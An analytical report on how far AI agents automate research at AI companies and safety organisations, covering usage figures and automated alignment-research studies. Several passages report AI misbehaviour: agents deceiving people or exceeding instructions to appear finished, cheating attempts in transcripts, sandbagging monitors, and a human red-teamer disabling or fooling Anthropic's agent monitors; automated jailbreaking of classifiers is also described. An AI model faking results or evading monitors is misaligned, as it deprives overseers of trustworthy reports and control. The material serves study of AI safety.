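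OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably inflates the success rates for open-ended research. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 can't be judged, the published success rate would be 67%, though only 40% of the tasks are known to have succeeded. Judging whether an agent correctly explained a strange result is much harder than checking whether a repaired training script works, so tasks of that kind, which are common for a safety team that studies deception, are more likely to be left out.

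In the November report, OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks had changed, which could account for a good part of the improvement. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If researchers learn to give it more routine tasks, so that these go from 30% to 70% of the total, its overall success rate rises from 25% to 45% with no change in the agent. OpenAI's models did get better during those months, so the change in tasks probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

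Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models efficiently. Safety teams train and test many small models, and few build large inference systems, so in this respect OpenAI's average may understate how much agents can do for a safety team. There is no similar reason for optimism about agents' ability to interpret results.

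### Who counts as a researcher

OpenAI calls almost everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", so the $600 median covers a mixed group of scientists, infrastructure engineers, project managers and support staff. People who spend the day in meetings would lower the median, and people who maintain large training systems might raise it. The usage figures cover most but not all of the organisation's coding agents, so the real totals are somewhat higher.

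Safety researchers are presumably in the group too, but the September post has no separate numbers for them. One reason OpenAI gives in the post for building an automated AI researcher is that it could also do safety and alignment research. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, a new member of the team at OpenAI hoped that other AI companies and safety organisations would publish similar data, so that people could see whether AI was speeding up safety or capabilities more.

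### The "automated research intern"

According to eWeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company two deadlines in October 2025. By September 2026 it should have an AI that could help with research as well as an intern, and by March 2028 a stronger system that could do a researcher's job. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline.

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is fairly modest, apart from the length of the tasks. People choose the question, define the task and can step in along the way, so the high rate of interventions doesn't contradict the claim. Such a system could be at AL3 or AL4 on the automation scale from AL0 to AL5, depending on how closely people direct it.

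The definition requires that the system "can" do these tasks but doesn't set a success rate. OpenAI says its measurements show that it reached the goal, but it doesn't state what success rate it required. Its remark about interventions concerns tasks of four to eight hours, which is at most one working day. An agent that finishes one three-day task in five would meet the definition in some sense, as would one that finishes four in five, but with the first, researchers would have to plan on doing most long tasks themselves.

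OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an automated AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Kahn says this system could set its own research questions, which the intern does not have to do.

### AI-written code at OpenAI

OpenAI seems to have no figure comparable to Anthropic's for merged code. Its September post doesn't give an AI-written share. Grendel1209 noticed an increase in lines per contributor in the November charts, but the extra lines could come from people or agents. Two statements from early 2026 put the share at 100%, but only for one person and one project.

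When asked how much of their coding AI did, an OpenAI researcher who posts under the pseudonym Roon answered "100%, I don't write code anymore" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). This answer is not good evidence about a whole company, because people who have stopped writing code may easily overestimate how many of their colleagues have done the same. For example, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, but a company spokesperson told Nolan that the figure was between 70% and 90%.

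OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes how a team used Codex to build an application of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for merging) a day. People could review these changes but didn't have to, and over time the team passed almost all reviewing to other agents. Even so, people's capacity for testing became the bottleneck. The team then made the application's screens, logs and performance data directly readable to Codex, so that agents could reproduce bugs and check their own fixes.

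The project shows that agents can write all the code for a large application, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's research code. A team that starts from nothing can arrange the whole codebase to suit agents, while researchers often work with training systems that other people built years ago. A mistake in an experiment can also be harder to notice than a broken button, because the experiment may run without errors and still give the wrong answer.

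### Google's share of new code

Google has published a share of AI-generated code since 2024, and the share has tripled.

| Date | Share of new code | How Google or the press described it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% | AI generates the code; engineers review it |
| 2025 | Around 30% | Generated by AI |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | Generated by AI |
| April 2026 | 75% | AI-generated and approved by engineers |

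Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced the first figure on an investor call. AleksandarK's *AI Contributes to 25% of Google's New Code, CEO Sundar Pichai Confirms* reported it as more than a quarter, and said engineers reviewed all of the AI's code before Google used it. Later articles often shorten this to 25%. Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* gives the figure of around 30% and covers the newest figure, 75%, which Pichai announced at the company's Cloud Next conference. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* also says that human developers review the AI's code.

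As AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% to 75%, its output relative to people's grew ninefold, from one line for every three that people wrote to three lines for every one. If people wrote as much code as before, Google's total output of new code tripled.

Google's wording suggests that it counts merged code, since engineers normally review code before merging it and seldom review one-off scripts. But code "generated by AI" could come from any kind of AI tool. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Pichai said the company's way of working had become "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents where they used to write prompts for an AI to complete. So the early figures probably consist largely of completions and short snippets, and the latest one probably includes much more work by coding agents. Google hasn't said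 how the 75% divides between them. The share includes both functions that an engineer starts and AI completes and whole programs that an engineer requests from an agent, though the engineer has much closer control over the former.

The statement that engineers approve the code implies that human review is required, unlike in OpenAI's million-line project, where it was optional. It doesn't specify how carefully the engineers read the code or how much of it they rewrite.

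Pichai also said that agents and engineers had completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. A migration moves existing software to a new system or language, and it suits agents well because they can use the old version as a reference for what the new one should do. Most safety experiments have no such reference, so the speed-up may not carry over to them. Semafor considered claims about such timescales almost impossible to check.

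Some Google employees are less impressed with the company's AI than Pichai is. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reported that employees were sharing jokes about how bad the AI was at coding and how it made their jobs harder. Jokes are weak evidence of how many people hold a view, and they don't contradict the 75% figure, because AI can generate most of the code and still leave engineers with a lot of tedious correcting.

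### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models and has its own safety researchers. There seem to be no public figures, for its staff overall or for its safety teams, on how much of their code AI writes, how long their agents run or how much of their work is automated.

Google's 75% doesn't show how much of Google DeepMind's code AI writes, because most of the company's engineers work on products such as Search, Android and its cloud services. If Google DeepMind wrote 3% of Google's new code, for example, raising its AI-written share from 0% to 100% would raise the company's figure by only three percentage points. A safety team within Google DeepMind would have an even smaller effect. The figure also probably leaves out one-off code, which may be a large part of what safety researchers write.

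Google's engineers generally use Gemini for coding, but The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It is unknown how much of their work they give to it, or whether any of them do safety research.

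## How much of this is known for safety teams in particular?

Outsiders know very little about how much of the work on AI safety teams is done by agents. The main figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover whole companies or research organisations, not safety teams specifically. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which has surveyed its staff, estimated how much of its computing power goes to safety work, and compared an automated system with people on one safety task. METR has described some of the automation in its own research. This evidence makes it fairly clear that safety researchers use agents for many kinds of coding, but it doesn't show whether agents do a larger or smaller share of the work on safety teams than on other teams.

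A company-wide average doesn't show how much of safety teams' code and experiments agents produce, because it would look much the same whether agents had changed those teams' work a great deal or hardly at all. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that existing data on automation, most of which comes from tests of what models can do, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

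### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an automated analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. The survey and interviews date from August 2025, and the transcripts from February and August of that year.

On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their daily work and thought it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Respondents may have differed on whether that includes work that still needs a light check. Either way, a typical respondent stayed closely involved in most of what Claude did.

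The August 2025 survey and Anthropic's R&D Automation Index probably measure different things, so their results can't be read as a single trend. A sizeable minority of survey respondents thought they could hand over more than 20% of their work, but six months later the index showed Claude leading under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Someone who hands Claude ten small chores a day may count all ten as delegated, while a rater who looks at the project they belong to may find that a person made nearly all the decisions.

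The survey would be weak evidence about safety staff even if Anthropic had published their answers separately. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from internal Slack posts. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams, or about three responses per team. Respondents weren't anonymous, and Anthropic says people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

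The transcripts are more useful because Anthropic divided them by team. It labelled each transcript from August 2025 with one main coding task, then calculated what share of each team's use went to each task. The Alignment & Safety team had the largest share for front-end development (code for what people see on a screen), though this was only 7.5% of its use. The team responsible for the later stages of Claude's training was just behind. Much of the front-end work was for visualising data.

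That percentage is the share of the team's Claude Code transcripts that were mainly front-end work, or about 75 sessions if the team had 1,000 in August. It doesn't show how much of the team's code Claude wrote or how many of its graphs Claude made. It counts against the idea that agents mostly tidied up safety researchers' graphs, since more than 90% of the sessions were mainly for something else. Some of those sessions may also have produced graphs, because Anthropic classified simple charts as data science.

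The clearest sign that agents increased the number of experiments came from a capabilities team. The pre-training team used 54.6% of its sessions to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. For Alignment & Safety, Anthropic identified visualisations as the distinctive use. The safety team may also have run extra experiments, but in summer 2025 the published evidence of this kind of help was stronger for capabilities.

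Anthropic's staff also said they tended to give Claude work that was boring, self-contained or easy to check, and code whose quality didn't matter much. One interviewee said throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". Staff made strategic decisions themselves, as well as design choices that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. A safety researcher with the same habits would have Claude write the script that runs a test for deception, but would decide for themselves what counts as deception.

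Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If they used Claude in 59% of their work, this comes to roughly 16% of everything they did. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The safety team's visualisations may well be in this category too. A researcher who can browse thousands of transcripts on a well-made page is more likely to notice that a model behaved strangely in a few of them.

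All these figures date from when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best models staff had, and use was changing quickly even then. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 per transcript to 21.2, and the average number of user messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Agents now work for hours at a time, so safety staff can almost certainly delegate more than the survey suggests.

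### Safety's share of computing power

Anthropic has published a more recent figure for safety work, but it measures computing power. IT之家 reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research.

Anthropic calls this estimate conservative because it excludes the compute for safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests and answers) and for work that improves both safety and capabilities. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful and probably safer, but none of that compute counts towards the 6%.

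Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, recommend treating mixed work the same way, but for a different purpose. They propose that AI companies slow down by moving compute away from capabilities research, and that auditors check whether they have done so. They define capabilities compute to include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, so that a company can't avoid the slowdown by relabeling its research. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline.

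Leaving out classifiers can have a large effect. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, with the rest going mainly to customers. The other research makes up about 6% of all research compute. Adding the classifiers to both the other research and the total raises that share to 11%. Anthropic's real classifiers could use much more or much less compute than the example assumes.

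The 6% is also a poor guide to how many people work on safety or how much code they produce. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic points out. If a fifth of a company's researchers worked on safety and used 6% of its compute, each would use, on average, about a quarter as much as a researcher elsewhere in the company. They could still run more experiments, since a test on a small model may need only a few chips for an hour.

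A single week may also be unusual. If safety research uses 60 of 1,000 units of compute, and a training run using 300 of the others ends, safety's share rises from 6% to 8.6% with no increase in safety research. Anthropic also expects its measurements to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. Moving compute from capabilities to safety would raise safety's share.

### The disputed 12%

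Anthropic published a second compute figure for the same week, about 12%, but news outlets disagree about what it measures. According to IT之家, it is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-driven work. If EconoTimes is right, the figure does not measure safety teams' work.

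IT之家's version seems more likely, because its article is much more detailed and appeared within a day of Anthropic's post, while EconoTimes ran a short item more than five weeks later. But EconoTimes could still be right. It also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and to set such a limit, Anthropic would first need to know what share they use now.

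On IT之家's reading, safety accounted for 6% of all research and development but 12% of the AI-driven work. Suppose all research and development uses 1,000 units of compute, of which safety uses 60, and agents drive work that uses 200. Safety's 12% of the agent-driven work is 24 units, so agents would drive 40% of the compute for safety research (24 of 60 units) and about 19% of the compute for everything else (176 of 940). The ratio stays at about two to one however much work is AI-driven, provided that this work is part of the total, as IT之家's wording suggests.

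Large training runs could explain the whole difference, so it may not mean that safety teams rely on agents twice as much as other teams do. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 units go to training one frontier model, and people launch and monitor that run themselves. Safety research then accounts for 60 of the remaining 500 units, or 12%. Anthropic would therefore get its 12% even if agents drove the same fraction of safety experiments as of all other experiments.

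If IT之家 reported the figure correctly, agents at Anthropic do a meaningful amount of safety research. The figure is only weak evidence that they do more safety research than other research at a similar scale.

### Automated attacks on Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic has automated at least one safety task, finding jailbreaks, far enough to compare the results with people's. Jailbreaks are ways to get a model to help with something that its safeguards are meant to block, and Anthropic runs bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding them. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all of its hundreds of bounty participants combined.

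Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system, which attacks the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. It counted the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

The result is impressive because Anthropic had set a high bar and was only moderately confident of reaching it. However, the test was whether the system's findings were more substantial "in aggregate", which takes some judgement. For example, if a system found 300 narrow jailbreaks and people found three that worked on almost any question, it wouldn't be obvious who did better.

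Jailbreaking a classifier is also an unusually good task to automate, because the attacker learns within seconds whether an attempt got through and can try again thousands of times. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has hidden goals gets no such signal. The people whose work the system matched were mostly outsiders, so this result doesn't show how much work the system took over from Anthropic's own safety staff, or how much of its code was written by agents.

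### METR and Epoch AI

METR tests models for dangerous abilities and studies how well companies can control them. Its two progress reports covering December 2025 to June 2026 don't give the share of its own code or experiments produced by AI, but they mention some automation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes automated monitors that the organisation uses to catch models cheating or deliberately underperforming in evaluations. Without these monitors, people would have to read far more transcripts or miss more cheating.

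Not all automation at a safety organisation involves AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June covers the release of Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations at very large scale. A researcher who uses software like this to launch a thousand tests has automated a lot of work, but may not have needed a coding agent to do it.

METR also hired researchers from top PhD programmes in the first half of 2026 and gave permanent jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors. Agents had clearly not removed its need for people who build and maintain software. It might have needed even more of them without agents, or agents might have made each new employee more useful.

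METR had been running trials that compared software developers' work with and without AI. These became unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR then began to explore other methods, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. Safety organisations could eventually apply this to their own transcripts to estimate how long the agents' work would have taken people, which is the most useful number for judging a ban.

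Anyone measuring this for a safety team would first have to separate agents that do research from agents that are the subject of it. In one set of METR's monitoring experiments, an agent worked on an assigned task while also attempting a second one, and another model reviewed its actions to try to detect the second task. The agent being tested may write a lot of code, but it isn't doing the researchers' work. Suppose five researchers each use agents for ten hours in a day, and also run 200 tests in which an agent works for four hours. The logs would show 850 hours of agent activity, but only 50 of those hours would have gone to helping with the research. Most product teams have this problem to a much smaller degree.

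Epoch AI is an independent research group that does some work similar to that of safety organisations, though it isn't one itself. On 17 November 2026 it published a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the models met the standard it sets for employees. A small safety organisation might well get the same result, because its research also involves a lot of analysis and writing that has to be right.

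Epoch AI's test is more relevant to how much work agents can lead than to how much code they write, because an agent can write every script for a study and still misread the main result.

Independent organisations may also use agents less because of the cost. OpenAI's median researcher was using agents at a rate of about $600 a day in August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October. At those rates, an organisation with 20 researchers would pay about $2.6 million and $10.6 million respectively for 220 working days. Many non-profits couldn't afford this without discounts, so the figures from inside AI companies probably overstate how much independent safety researchers use agents.

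### Reasons for a higher share on safety teams

Agents are well suited to the one-off code that probably makes up much of what safety teams write. Nobody has to maintain a script that produces one graph, so it matters less if the code is ugly. Anthropic's staff said they were happy to hand such code to agents.

Small experiments also avoid some of the difficulties agents have with large codebases. One of Anthropic's interviewees said the biggest obstacle to using Claude was that it lacked so much of what they knew about their team's code. An engineer who maintains a huge training system has years of such knowledge, but a safety researcher starting a new project to test a small model may have almost none, and an agent can read the whole project in a minute.

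Many parts of an experiment are also easy to check. For example, a faster version of an evaluation should give the same scores as the slow one. In its report for March to June, METR said that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing programs and making code run faster. Safety teams need a lot of this kind of work, even if they seldom publish papers about it.

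### Reasons for a lower share

Other parts of safety research are among the things agents do worst. METR found agents significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would behave. Researchers who design safeguards against a deceptive model have to think about these things, because they need to anticipate what the model might try, including after it learns about the safeguard.

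METR gave an example from its own work in which a human did the most important part. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, partly because monitors would have read their reasoning and caught them while they were still planning, so a person had to do it.

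This is consistent with the success of Anthropic's automated red-teaming because the tasks differ. A system that attacks a classifier can make thousands of attempts and immediately see which ones worked. METR's researcher had to understand an unfamiliar company's systems, find a weak point and avoid detection. Both would appear as "red-teaming" in a list of safety tasks, but agents may soon do nearly all of the classifier attacks and little of the kind of work METR's researcher did.

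Safety researchers also have more reason than most to distrust an agent's report of success. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. If an agent fakes a result in a safety evaluation, researchers may publish a false finding that a model is safe.

This checking takes time and skill. Some of Anthropic's staff spent longer on tasks with Claude than they would have without it, because they had to clean up its code or work out what the code did. A security engineer there described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of mistake that takes experience to spot. Other employees worried that giving Claude so much of their coding would make them lose the skills they needed to supervise it. A safety team that shared this worry might keep some work for people.

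### Which way the difference probably goes

These differences may hardly matter for the AI-written share of code, because that share is already close to 100%. Suppose AI writes 95% of a company's one-off code and 85% of its merged code. A safety team whose code is 80% one-off would then have an AI-written share of 93%, and a product team whose code is 40% one-off would have a share of 89%. The gap is so small that an outsider would learn very little from seeing both figures.

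The share of work that agents lead could differ more, even between teams that use the same agents in the same way. As an invented example, suppose agents lead 40% of the tasks that involve building and running experiments, and 10% of all other tasks. On a team where building and running make up 60% of the tasks, agents would lead 28% of the work. On a team where they make up 40%, because people spend more of their time choosing questions and reading transcripts, agents would lead 22%.

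AI probably writes at least as large a share of the code on AI companies' safety teams as it does across each company, if one-off code is counted. Agents probably lead a somewhat smaller share of the work on these teams than across the company. Both shares are probably lower at independent organisations. Agents may lead much of the work on a team that runs a standard set of evaluations on every new model, but very little on a team that is trying to work out what a good evaluation for deception would be.

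Companies could replace this guesswork with data. CSET has called for more systematic collection of evidence on automation, and the proposal by Dean and Larsen would produce suitable records as a side effect. They want each company to log every research job that uses its chips, record which agent started it, and classify it as capabilities research or not. A company could then calculate what share of its safety research jobs agents launch and compare it with the share for capabilities. Each share would be an upper limit on how much agents lead, because they also launch many experiments that people have designed. The public disclosure that Dean and Larsen propose would include only the division of compute and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities.

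Anthropic may already have better data on safety teams. If a tenth of the roughly 15,000 tasks behind its index came from safety researchers, the company could calculate a separate index for them from about 1,500 tasks.

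## Which safety experiments have agents carried out from start to finish?

Agents have run at least two large series of safety experiments with little human help, both at Anthropic. In the first, published in April 2026, they looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In the second, from summer 2026, they tried to train ten known faults, such as deception, out of small models. The agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, thought of methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. People chose the problems and decided how to score the answers. Agents have done much worse on open research questions, which have no score to aim for.

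### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, some of which are wrong. If the strong model learns to copy those labels, mistakes included, it performs no better than the weak model. The aim is to find a training method that makes it perform better.

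Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the fraction of a performance gap that a method recovered. The floor was the weak teacher's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on the correct answers:

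gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the study's researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best one recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of model access and computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. With the invented numbers above, the researchers' best method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4%.

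The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers tuned existing methods rather than trying to invent new ones, and the agents started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, so part of the 97% probably comes from picking whatever happened to do well on that test. They also worked for much longer than the two researchers, who put in 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, the human work would have cost $16,800, which is close to the agents' total cost, and the agents scored far higher.

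Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports how the agents' methods performed on other kinds of data. The best method recovered 94% of the gap when the models had to check answers to maths problems, and 47% when they had to check code. Another method recovered 75% on maths but made performance worse on code.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. This method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly by looking at which reply the strong model already favours. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, by having the model answer with a single letter, so the failure is weak evidence about the agents' other methods. The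 method probably wasn't the agents' best. Anthropic described it as their best in the shorter account, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap.

People contributed more to this study than its direction, though Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that setting the direction was their only meaningful role. The researchers also built the datasets and worked hard to remove patterns that would let an agent score well without solving the problem. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70% of the gap. People also chose the problem, which Anthropic considers "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success.

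### Training ten faults out of small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved on to ten faults that safety researchers already know how to test for, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, publicly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, read what the other agents had found and tried again.

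The score again measured how much of a gap a method closed, but this time the upper end of the gap was a perfect result. A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half its gap. In the April study, a method could score 100% by matching what the same model achieved with correct answers. That is usually easier than getting a perfect result, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

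Each fault had three to five benchmarks (standard tests with automatic scoring). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

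According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception, they closed an average of 85% over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers.

The researchers who worked on deception were among 28 whom Anthropic recruited to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't test or revise it. The agents made more than 150 attempts in one deception run, and the best attempt counted. The 85% is therefore an average of the agents' best results, compared with a 20% average for the researchers' untested first ideas. The difference between the best method from each side is much smaller. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at very roughly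 two thirds of the gap.

The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed a check on the model's general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who could run the experiment might have found and fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

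The agents didn't seem to need a person's idea to start from. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal. But they relied heavily on published research. Every run began with a survey of it, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a version of the report with long appendices, prints the best human and agent proposals for deception side by side. Both proposals train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

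### Whether the fixes hold up elsewhere

An agent that sees its benchmark scores after every attempt may learn to satisfy the benchmarks without fixing the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore withheld one benchmark for each fault. For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The researchers also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over.

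Their third test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke a fault over several turns of conversation and a judge model rates the response from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every fault, though sometimes by much less than expected from the benchmarks. On deception, the winning method lowered the rating from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the possible improvement, compared with about 80% of the gap closed on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the rankings did just as well. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the possible improvement.

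The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. People chose the benchmarks for the main runs and inspected samples of each by hand, so they deserve some of the credit for the fixes that worked more widely.

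All ten fixes also made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of the faults. The fixes still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A small share of the agents' transcripts, 39 of about 1,600, contained attempts to cheat.

### Working on an early version of Claude

Anthropic also ran a test closer to its own needs. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy of the model saved partway through training, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults at the same time, and it could create training data but not change the training method.

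Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

This went better than the April attempt with Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agent worked directly on the large model. In April, the researchers had taken a method that agents developed on small models and hoped it would transfer to a large one. Working directly on a large model avoids relying on that transfer, but each attempt needs more computing power.

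The result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit used to evaluate its work, while the company's training has to address many faults besides these ten. Chen and colleagues make a similar point, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 is also only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index of general capability (156 versus 158), so the run does little to test whether a weak model can align a far stronger one.

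### Choosing the next experiment

In both Anthropic studies, agents could make up for poor judgement by making many attempts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement more directly by measuring how much computing time a model needs to reach a given result. Its eight tasks come from AI development in general, but they include safety work on making models resist adversarial prompts.

The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

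Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40. This estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37 times, because there were few tasks and Opus 5.5 refused one of them. The trend is clearer, with the efficiency of the best models doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

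These tasks came with a clear score, which many safety projects lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. The human experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates the model's efficiency, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. But a model that depends on a clear score will be less useful on projects where the safety team has to work out its own measure of success.

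The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models and people both lacked original ideas, though, since none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature.

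TasteVal starts from a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to measuring this by having models compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts.

### Questions without a score

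*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing agents on an ordinary research project. The group behind it includes Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The group gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work. One question came from researchers at the Institute and was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's summer study. They had six days, $3,000 each for model use, and computing power for experiments.

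The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken computing environments and produced complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents started with hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers found serious flaws in the drafts, the agents added caveats to their findings and kept the same research design. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

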